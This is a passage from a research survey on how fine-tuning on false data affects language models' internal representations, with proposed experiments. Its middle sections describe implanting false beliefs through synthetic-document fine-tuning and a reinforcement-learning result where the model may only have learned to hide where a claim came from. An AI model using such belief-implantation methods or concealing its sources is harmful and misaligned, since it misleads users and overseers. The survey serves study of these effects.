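Correct answers that depend on a coherent world model produce a gradient only if the training data contain examples of them, so having many such answers does not by itself protect the world model. For example, a model fine-tuned only on false distances gets no correction from the compass directions it could have given. Coherence can still influence which changes are easiest to learn, but it adds no gradient to counter the false data.

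The view that shared representations spread the effects of bad data also requires those representations to govern learning. Nadaf's experiment is some direct evidence that they can, because removing persona directions identified before the bad training changed what the model learned. Whether a readable representation governs learning probably depends on the representation and the task. In Park's network, it differed between angles and distances.

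Nishi and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the contradiction also matters. A small falsehood that nearly fits the existing structure might do too little damage elsewhere to show up in general tests, while a large one might disrupt many unrelated answers. This would be consistent with *Knowingly Wrong*, where worse answers caused more misalignment, though misalignment and lost knowledge are different harms.

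Applying these findings to fine-tuning on false answers requires extrapolation. The Park and Vafa studies used true or consistent data, and Nishi and colleagues inserted false facts by editing the weights rather than fine-tuning. To find out whether the same mechanisms explain resistance, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on false answers and track both its behaviour and the shared representation.

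## How to tell whether a representation is robust

The four views imply different standards for whether a representation is still intact during fine-tuning on false answers. Someone who thinks fine-tuning mostly changes outputs may be satisfied if a probe can still read the old fact. Someone who thinks resistance shows well-formed representations needs stronger evidence, because they attribute resistance to an encoding that many answers depend on. They need to know that the model still uses the fact, since a probe may be able to read it even if no answers depend on it anymore.

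Slocum and colleagues made one of the most thorough attempts to measure behaviour and representation for the same facts. They studied belief depth, which is how much an implanted falsehood behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Belief depth depends on whether the model uses the falsehood in related tasks, whether it maintains the falsehood when challenged, and whether its activations for the falsehood resemble those for true statements.

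### Implanting false claims

They used 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Level | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
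| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | Basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each claim, they prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then tried to implant it in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- Prompting puts the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation. They used the most effective of 20 prompts written by another model.
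- Mechanistic editing changes the weights directly, as ROME does. The method handles only short statements, so they split each description into single sentences.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning used LoRA and mixed the 40,000 documents about each claim with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages, together with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

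### Use and challenge

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks that depended on a claim but didn't ask about it. For the cake claim, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models usually answered as if the claim were true, although less often for egregious claims in practical tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce this behavior.

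Direct questions alone would have missed some of these differences. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them more varied, answers to direct questions hardly changed, while answers to indirect questions fitted the false claim much more often.

They then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Document-trained models usually kept it and often argued back, though they gave up some egregious claims. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer made almost no difference.

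The results could depend on the test. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Telling a model to scrutinise its reasoning can therefore detect at least some cases in which it is only pretending.

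### Why the two kinds of truth probe disagreed

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about real companies, artists, plants and other subjects. They then applied the probes to pairs of answers about each implanted claim. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes usually classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false.

The probes gave this result for prompted models as well as document-trained ones, even though the prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged. When the researchers reran the probes with the instruction to scrutinise beliefs, the readings moved back towards the truth more in the prompted models than in the document-trained ones. An ordinary truth probe seems to measure how a model encodes a claim in the current context, which may be a poor guide to how easily that encoding will change.

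The test of the adversarial probes was harder. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics to label the implanted falsehoods as false and real facts as true, then tested it on the remaining topic. This gave each probe a chance to find any single direction in the activations that reliably separated the two. The probes caught most of the falsehoods implanted with documents, but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

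Both kinds of probe can be right about the same activations. Suppose a model encodes each statement with two numbers, t for truth and u for how surprising the claim sounds:

| Statement | t | u | Ordinary probe (t) | Adversarial probe (t − 2u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted falsehood | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary probe's training data has no variation in u, so the probe relies on t and classifies the implanted falsehood as true. The adversarial probe is trained on other implanted falsehoods and learns to detect them from u. The two tests also used models of different sizes and different numbers of implanted facts, so the difference in probes may not fully explain why the results disagree.

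Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves what it was taught. They broke one adversarial probe into sparse autoencoder features and found that some respond to false statements, while others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal and conventional. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have picked up on that wording. They included implanted true facts in the probe's training data to keep it from merely recognising synthetic material. Without those facts, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, which suggests that document training leaves traces unrelated to truth.

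### What belief depth says about resistance

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were easier to dislodge, and the model represented them differently from real knowledge. The most plausible claims generally withstood challenge and had representations that resembled those of real knowledge. We would expect this if well-integrated representations made behaviour harder to change.

However, the pressure came from prompts and debate, which don't change the weights. A model that defends a claim in conversation might still lose it after brief training on the truth. The subtle claims also weaken the connection between resistance and representation, because the models mostly kept them when challenged even though the adversarial probes could pick them out. Plausibility might affect both resistance and representation without either causing the other.

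The implanting itself is closer to the main question, because the synthetic documents are bad data. Most claims took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents helped more with egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from the probability the original model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The first view requires this kind of advance prediction, but this one is based on the model's outputs rather than its internal representations. A low probability might reflect a coherent encoding of the subject, or many repetitions of one true sentence in pretraining.

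### Claims supplied in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. Their belief rate is the share of answers that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

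They also used a Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the activations. This refinement of the logit lens estimates how a middle layer's activations will affect the final output. The words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the new model they were about as weak as in a model trained on documents about that one claim.

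When a user said that authoritative sources contradicted the claim, the new model abandoned it more readily than the model trained on that claim alone. The lens readings had shown no sign of this difference. A reading that indicates a model does not represent a claim as false is therefore poor evidence that the model will keep asserting the claim when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose, and on some tests matched that of models trained on a single claim. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, and they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from.

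Training on documents about a single claim made the models worse at telling real entities from invented ones, a side effect that the new method mostly avoided. A false fact can therefore seem well established in a model that has become generally worse at distinguishing what is real.

### What a probe can miss

A probe can detect information that is useless for the model's task, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help, because it never varied. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

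Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a network's input. With random starting embeddings, accuracy fell to 60–63%. A fine-tuned language model also retains much from earlier training, so an old fact could stay readable after the model stops using it.

Even a truth probe that tracks something the model uses may rely heavily on features that hardly affect the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined such a probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They ranked sparse autoencoder features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

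In five repeats, removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 10.5% of the answers on average. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 5.9%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The method itself causes some of this gap, because one of the rankings selects for an effect on the answer. More worryingly, in the main test, removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Fine-tuning might likewise change a truth score a lot, including the surviving belief measured in *Knowingly Wrong*, by altering features that have little effect on what the model does.

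A probe can also fail to find information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the model's answer, although a probe could only weakly read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could read the count well from the same positions, but altering the activations there no longer affected the answer.

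### What a CKA score can hide

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that CKA reliably matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, while several other measures do not. But two models with a high CKA score may still encode different things, and the score can be low even when nothing important has changed.

Unrelated activations can get a high CKA similarity score when there are far fewer inputs than activations per input. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared two sets of random numbers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 activations per input, and obtained a CKA of 0.976. A corrected version of the measure gave 0.001. The uncorrected score is high because random lists this long are nearly at right angles to one another, so every input is about equally far from every other in both sets. For n inputs and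 d activations per input, the uncorrected score is roughly d / (d + n), which here is 8,192 / 8,392. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions, which makes the error smaller.

CKA can also stay high when crucial information is lost, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that this can happen when the lost information lies in low-variance directions. Suppose a model's activations vary independently along two directions, one for a statement's topic, with variance 100, and one for its truth, with variance 1. If fine-tuning erased the truth direction, CKA would still be 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)), or 0.99995.

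A single outlier can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 reviews lie on a line, half at +1 for good restaurants and half at −1 for bad ones. If one review moves 100 units at right angles to the line, CKA with the original arrangement falls to 0.02, although a probe can still sort every review correctly. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a similar case, in which moving one input brought the CKA of two identical representations close to zero. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) found that the score can often be changed easily without much effect on what a model does.

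A falsehood about one fact might therefore leave CKA almost untouched, while a harmless change in scale along one direction could lower it considerably.

### What activation patching can create

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. For example, a researcher could save a layer's activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations contain something that can determine the answer, which is stronger evidence than a probe gives.

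The method becomes less reliable when researchers copy only one direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can activate a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for good reviews and −1 for bad ones, but it doesn't affect later layers. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for every review.

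Copying the whole state from a good review to a bad one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. Copying only the part along the diagonal between the two activations gives (0, 1). The second activation now has a value it never takes in ordinary use, and the answer changes. A researcher might conclude that the model encodes sentiment along the diagonal, but the patch itself created the effect.

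Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models. They also showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit, which can change a factual answer whether or not the fact was stored in those weights. This may help explain why mechanistic edits can change one answer without changing the rest of the model's behaviour to match. Other researchers dispute their interpretation of at least one case as a dormant pathway.

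*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that does not depend on settling that dispute. It proves that if someone splits a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the example above, one diagonal has an effect of +1, the other has −1, and the whole has none.

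Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction changed the answer to a question about a film review three times as much as copying the entire final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. So a strong effect from a learned direction is not enough to show that fine-tuning left the original mechanism in place.

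### What ablation can leave undetected

Ablation means removing something from a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour suffers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information that a probe detects. If performance falls much more than it does after a random removal of the same size, the model probably depends on that information. No change in performance is harder to interpret.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested small networks that predict closing brackets in nested strings such as ([{}]). Their probes could partly read how deeply nested each position was. Removing that information from the activations did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. But when they stopped the network from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage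 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculations that determine where attention goes, they found that the network used the depth and distance directions. Their first ablation had missed this contribution, and could have suggested that the network encoded depth without using it.

Redundant representations or alternative pathways can also preserve a model's behaviour after an ablation, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Makelov and colleagues cite work on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. The problem would be especially serious in a fractured model with several copies of the same fact, because removing any one copy might change nothing even if the model normally used all of them.

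## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Every method for examining representations can give misleading results, so a test of the four views also needs to compare models or datasets that differ only in the factor that matters according to one view. Researchers have run parts of all five experiments proposed here, but nobody seems to have run any of them in full.

### Learning a falsehood and learning a new fact

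A model may take 400 steps to learn a falsehood because of what it already knows about the subject, or because it is slow to learn anything. To find out which, researchers could teach some copies of a model a set of falsehoods and other copies a matched set of new facts, with the same settings, and calculate

corrected resistance = median steps to learn a falsehood / median steps to learn a matched new fact

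At a value of 1, falsehoods are no harder to learn than new facts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to learn a falsehood | 400 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Steps to learn a new fact | 320 | 50 | 500 |
| Corrected resistance | 1.25 | 3 | 3 |

Model A takes more steps than Model B to learn a falsehood, so its raw resistance is higher. But Model A is also slow to learn new facts, and after correcting for this, Model B is more resistant. The last column shows a version of Model B with rescaled weights, which gives the same outputs but learns everything ten times as slowly. The rescaling raises Model B's raw resistance far above Model A's but doesn't change its corrected resistance.

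If the falsehoods and the new facts depend on different weights in a real model, rescaling could slow the learning of one much more than the other, as it did with the two paths in the four-weight network. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison after several different rescalings. If the ratio varies a lot, it reflects the curvature of the loss more than what the model knows.

A ratio above 1 can also arise because a model initially gives the falsehoods a lower probability than the new answers. Suppose both models start with a probability of 0.01 for each falsehood and 0.125 for the answer to each new question, and that an answer counts as learned at 0.9. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), then have to rise by 6.8 for a falsehood and 4.1 for a new fact. A model that raised both at the same speed would have a ratio of about 1.6. Model B's ratio is nearly twice that, so something other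 than its initial confidence must be slowing its learning of the falsehoods. Model A's ratio is lower than its initial confidence alone would produce.

The new facts are difficult to choose because they must contradict nothing but otherwise resemble the falsehoods. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) turned "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" into "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". That example is probably too easy, because the person's name contains the answer. It would be better to invent only the person and keep a real language.

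Existing work suggests several other controls. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) rejected 12.6% of the invented facts because the model already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou also used different wordings for training and testing. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* reports that models learn facts sooner if they already partly know them, so the new facts also need similar starting probabilities. Both sets of training examples should be equally varied, because *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples did.

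Clemente and colleagues have run a simple version of the comparison on small, older models. With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn facts that contradicted what they had already learned as to learn facts that didn't, which is a corrected resistance of about 2. However, in the main experiments, the researchers had trained the models on the contradicted facts only shortly beforehand, so the figure is weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

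When trained using LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models struggled to learn the contradictions but still lost much of their unrelated knowledge. A model can therefore resist learning a falsehood but lose other knowledge during the training, and testing only the trained facts would miss that loss.

Learning new facts also does some damage to what a model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on facts left out of the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned unfamiliar facts, but it stayed stable when the training data contained only familiar ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that old knowledge declines quickly during fine-tuning, while new knowledge builds up more slowly. Researchers should therefore measure the damage from falsehoods against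 a model trained on new facts, not one with no further training. Contradictions still look worse against that baseline. In Clemente and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60% after as few as 10 to 100 contradictions, but GPT-2 still scored about 93% after learning 1,000 new facts.

A competing answer doesn't always slow learning much. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B wrong answers about invented entities, trained it on a stream of other facts, and then taught it the right answers. Learning a right answer took about 5% more effort if the model had first learned a wrong one, and in two of three runs the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The model had partly forgotten the wrong answers by then. Still, the result suggests that one memorised sentence offers little resistance, so any large effect would have to come from how well a fact is established or what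 else depends on it.

If resistance comes from well-formed representations, facts with many connections to other knowledge should be the hardest to change. Researchers could test this by comparing well-connected facts with isolated ones that the model states with equal confidence. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found something closer to the opposite. Among facts that models already answered correctly, updates were more likely to corrupt popular facts with many connections, and updates to such facts spread errors more widely. This fits the view that shared representations spread the effects of bad data.

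*LMEnt* (2025) found evidence for the opposite, but with prompts instead of fine-tuning. It tested whether models would complete "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" with "Rome". After about one pass through the training data, the models held rigidly to strongly associated facts despite such prompts. Both results could be right because a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a fact that is hard to override in conversation may still be easy to damage in training.

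### Equal accuracy with different representations

Park's networks reached high accuracy on their tasks with quite different maps of the same cities. Researchers could train one group of networks on distances alone and another on all seven tasks, stopping each network's training when it reached a chosen accuracy and loss on distances. They could then fine-tune all the networks on false distances for 100 of the cities. Matching loss as well as accuracy ensures that neither group starts out more confident.

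The two groups would still have different training histories. In the same number of steps, a seven-task network sees only about a seventh as many distance questions as a distance-only network. The researchers can't equalise both steps and distance questions, so they should run the experiment once with each held equal.

More than two groups would be better. Of the possible combinations of the seven tasks, 64 include distances. Training one network on each of these would produce a range of maps, and the researchers could check whether a map's quality predicts resistance. Before any bad training, they could measure that quality with a probe and also by teaching each network true answers about a few new cities, to see whether it places them on the existing map. The second measurement matters because a map that a probe can read doesn't always determine how the network learns.

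Distances are an awkward choice of task because Park found that the seven-task network learned new distances outside the map its tasks shared. The researchers should repeat the experiment with false angles, since training on true angles carried over to other tasks. If only the angle experiment showed a difference between the groups, resistance would depend on how the task uses the map.

Varying the training order is another way to produce different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on identical data containing all ten digits.

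Mutlu decided in advance that two networks matched if both scored at least 97% and their scores differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard, yet their average CKA in two chosen layers was only about 0.86. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 steps of identical training.

The networks in these pairs had the same architecture and had seen the same digits, which makes them useful for testing resistance. But it isn't clear that either had a better representation. With 500 labelled examples per digit, new linear probes read the digits almost equally well from both. The matched networks also disagreed on about 3% of images, despite their equal accuracy. Mutlu's pairs never trained on wrong labels. If they did, and the two members of a pair differed in resistance, researchers would still have to work out which feature of the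 representations was responsible.

### Random errors and a mirrored map

Krestnikov compared random errors with consistent ones in models trained from scratch. The same comparison should be possible when fine-tuning a seven-task network that already has an accurate map of the cities.

A mirrored map is an appealing alternative world because it is wrong but consistent. However, mirroring every city would change only the answers about compass directions. Distances, areas and perimeters would stay the same, and so would angles if the task ignores the direction of the turn.

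The researchers should therefore mirror one group of cities and leave the others where they are. Suppose two cities in the group are at 3 and −1 on an east–west line, and the mirror is at 0. Mirroring moves them to −3 and 1, which are still 4 apart. But the distance from the first city to an unmirrored city at 10 rises from 7 to 13.

They could compare three kinds of wrong answers about this group:

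- Scattered: for each question, they rearrange the cities' positions at random and calculate the answer from the new arrangement.
- Shuffled: they rearrange the positions at random once and calculate all the wrong answers from that arrangement.
- Mirrored: they calculate all the wrong answers from the mirrored positions.

The shuffled world is as consistent as the mirrored one, but the network would have to learn it city by city. If the network learned the mirrored world much faster, the simplicity of the false rule would matter as well as its consistency. The questions, the share of wrong answers and the average size of the errors should be the same in all three conditions.

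The experiments should also vary the share of wrong answers, and could use the same levels as *Layer of Truth*, which used 10, 50, 90 and 100% false text. If resistance comes from the data, the model should start giving the mirrored answers once they make up more than half of the answers about a city, but scattered answers should need a much larger majority to have that effect.

Comparing the true answer with a single false one would exaggerate resistance to scattered errors. When Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one, small models preferred the correct solution in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The researchers should therefore compare the true answer's probability with the combined probability of all the wrong answers they could have generated.

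Testing the other tasks would be the most informative measurement. After fine-tuning a network on false angles, the researchers could ask it for compass directions and calculate where each city would have to be for those directions to be right. These positions should shift toward the mirrored ones if shared representations spread bad data, and should not change if fine-tuning affects only outputs. The view that resistance shows well-formed representations leads to a clear prediction only for scattered errors. Its supporters would have to say in advance whether an accurate map should also resist a false one that is equally coherent.

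Researchers could run a similar test on ordinary text. Krestnikov prepared Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". In another version, each name became a random name of the same type. A test on text also has to control for style. *Knowingly Wrong* did this by pairing each set of false answers with a true set written in the same way, so that any effect of the style would appear in both.

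### Strengthening or damaging a representation

If strong representations make a model resistant, strengthening one by a known amount should increase resistance by an amount that can be predicted from the earlier calculation with a linear readout. Suppose a layer encodes sentiment with strength a, and the readout multiplies it by a weight w. Doubling a and halving w leaves every output the same but makes the pull toward the true sentiment four times as strong, because that pull is proportional to a². The pull toward each review's own label doesn't change. With 40% of the labels flipped, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 give pulls toward the true sentiment of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 times the learning rate.

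This is another function-preserving rescaling, so two of the views overlap here, and the change could count as either a stronger encoding of the concept or higher curvature of the loss. The rescaling should also make the model learn consistently reversed labels about four times as fast. If an experiment confirmed this, the stronger encoding would protect only against scattered errors, and calling it robust without stating that limit would be misleading.

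To damage a representation, the researchers could add random noise along the sentiment direction in the activations, then retrain only the output layer until accuracy and confidence return to their original levels. As a control, they would add the same amount of noise along a random direction and retrain the output layer in the same way. They could repeat this with several amounts of noise to check whether resistance falls steadily as the damage increases. They should also look for backup copies of the sentiment encoding.

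Another approach is to intervene while the model learns from bad data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes two existing methods. Concept ablation removes chosen directions from the activations at every training step:

h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the list of activations and the columns of Q are the directions to remove. Preventative steering instead adds a fixed vector for an unwanted trait during training. Since the activations already contain the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. Both interventions stop when training ends.

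Nadaf ran an experiment of this kind by removing persona directions during fine-tuning. The equivalent for false facts would be to remove or steer along a truth direction. If the model learned the falsehoods just as quickly without that direction, learning them probably wouldn't depend on it, even if a probe could use it to tell true statements from false ones. The experiment should include new true facts as a control, because if the model couldn't learn those either, the removal would have been too destructive to isolate an effect on falsehoods.

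*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* describes experiments that fine-tuned small transformers on text that left out some rules of an artificial grammar. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their representations of the rules lasted far longer. Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could make the representations last even longer, but the models stopped using the rules just as quickly.

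In this case, the behaviour changed even though the representations were intact. But they were intact in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger representation would have done. The fine-tuning data also omitted the old rules but didn't contradict them.

The reverse comparison, between models with the same representation but different accuracy, would also be useful. Park's networks may make it possible. In a network trained on angles, the map was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, but accuracy kept improving. The researchers could take copies from different points after that and fine-tune each on the same false answers. If later copies were more resistant, the quality of the map could not explain the difference.

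### What remains after bad fine-tuning

The last experiment would examine a model repeatedly during bad fine-tuning. Each time, researchers would test its answers, its internal representation and how quickly the right answers return.

The behavioural tests should include indirect tasks and challenges like those Slocum and colleagues used, as well as questions in other languages.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* adds a test of whether a model can still use something it no longer produces. The researchers trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but for some time afterwards it could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. Similarly, a model trained to name Lyon as the capital of France might still predict the rest of a story that depends on the capital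 being Paris.

Next, the researchers would check whether a probe can still read the original fact, and whether copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restores the right answer. They should use both the old probe and a newly trained one, in case fine-tuning has only rotated the representation.

To measure recovery, researchers would retrain the model on some of the right answers and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did with biographies. They also need a comparison with facts the model never knew, which Zhou included. Before the stream of other training, Zhou's model had learned some facts correctly and had seen the names and answers for others only separately. Relearning the known facts later took about 0.7 fewer updates than learning the others. A completely new fact took about four updates, so the saving was 18%, much smaller than the recovery some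 other studies report. Without the comparison, someone might have taken all of the model's quick learning as evidence of memory.

The researchers could also locate any remaining knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did this with speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. It swapped layers between these models and models that had not learned the first language, briefly trained the joins, and measured how quickly each combination learned that language. If transferring a layer also transfers the ability to learn the language faster, that layer probably holds some of the remaining knowledge.

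With these measurements, the researchers could place each model in the table of four outcomes. Behaviour has held if the model's scores fall within the range scored by copies fine-tuned on clean data with different seeds. The representation has held if a probe can still read it, patching it changes the answer as it did before, and the model relearns the right answers faster than it learns facts it never knew. If the results of these three tests conflict, the researchers should report the conflict and leave the model out of the table.

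The threshold for saying a model "held" has to be based on how much models vary across seeds. Zhou planned to count two models as equivalent only if a measure of the distance between their outputs was at most 0.03. But models with the same history and different seeds turned out to be about 0.04 apart, so even they would have failed the test.

A model's place in the table can also change during training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* found that lowering the learning rate η delays changes in the representation even more than changes in behaviour. The number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η² for the representation and 1/η for behaviour. The slower change seems to come from random variation between batches, which gradually moves the weights even after the model has learned the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at a learning rate of 0.0001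 a model's behaviour changes after 100 steps and its representation after 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the behaviour would change after 1,000 steps and the representation after 1,000,000.

| Learning rate | Behaviour changes after | Representation changes after | Outcome at 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10,000 steps | 100,000,000 steps | Both held |
| 0.0001 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | Behaviour changed, representation held |
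| 0.0003 | 33 steps | 1,111 steps | Both changed |

Training the same model on the same data for the same number of steps can have three outcomes. In one of them, the model still gives the right answers but no longer relies on its old representation. To find such cases, researchers would look for models that still answer correctly but on which patches that worked before fine-tuning no longer work.

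### What each view predicts

| Experiment | Resistance shows well-formed representations | Resistance comes from data and optimiser | Shared representations spread bad data | Fine-tuning changes outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods and new facts | Falsehoods take longer, especially about well-connected facts | The ratio follows starting probabilities and shifts with rescaling | Falsehoods about well-connected facts damage more other answers | Falsehoods are about as easy as new facts, and the old facts stay readable |
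| Equal accuracy, different maps | Networks with better maps resist more | Networks with equal loss and learning speed resist equally | Seven-task networks also change on untrained tasks | Answers change, but the maps stay readable |
| Scattered and mirrored errors | Networks with accurate maps resist scattered errors | The most common answer wins | Mirrored errors spread to untrained tasks | Only the trained task changes |
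| Stronger or weaker representation | Resistance rises and falls with strength | Resistance changes only if learning speed does | A stronger shared feature spreads consistent errors further | Answers change at the same pace, whatever the strength |
| After bad fine-tuning | Models that keep the right answers still use the old representation | Survival depends on learning rate and length of training | Correcting a few answers restores many others | Probes and patches still work, and right answers return quickly |

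Some of these predictions are compatible, since a network could resist scattered errors because of its map and still spread mirrored errors through it. The predictions conflict most clearly on how rescaling affects corrected resistance, whether the map matters when loss and learning speed are equal, and whether false answers move cities on untrained tasks.

### Seeds and learning rates

Single runs would be close to useless for experiments with heavy label noise. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the four Llama-2 runs with 40% of labels flipped scored between 27.2% and 95.7%, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 150 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two models' averages. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and experiments with less noise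 would probably need far fewer runs. Publishing every score would also help, since an average of 73% describes none of those four runs well.

A comparison at one learning rate can be misleading too. Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps versions of Llama-3.1-8B took to relearn material that different methods had removed. At a learning rate of 0.000001, one version took 120 steps and another took about 300. At ten times that rate, both took about 23. Someone who tested only the lower rate would have concluded that the slower version was much more resistant.

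Researchers should therefore test every model at several learning rates and show the whole curve. If they need a single figure, they could report the result at the rate where each model learns the new facts best, choosing that rate before they look at the results for the falsehoods. For the corrected measure, a model may not learn some facts within the step limit. Leaving those facts out would make a resistant model look less resistant, but survival analysis can include them as facts that took longer than the limit.

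### Test contamination

Contamination could affect both halves of the corrected measure. If a supposedly new fact was in the pretraining data, the model will learn it too quickly, and the ratio will be too high. If a falsehood is a common misconception, the model may have read it many times, and the ratio will be too low. Using facts about invented people and places avoids the first problem. To detect the second, researchers could check the probability the model gives to each falsehood before fine-tuning and search the pretraining data where it is public.

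Standard benchmarks are a poor choice for measuring what survives fine-tuning on bad data. A model may have memorised the questions, as Qwen had with MATH-500, and memorised answers might withstand bad data differently from answers the model works out. The completion test that Wu and colleagues used on Qwen would catch some of these cases. Training examples for a truth probe should come from subjects that don't appear in the fine-tuning data.

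### How many models a correlation needs

To show that better representations generally go with more resistance, researchers would have to compare many models. An approximate formula for the number needed is

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

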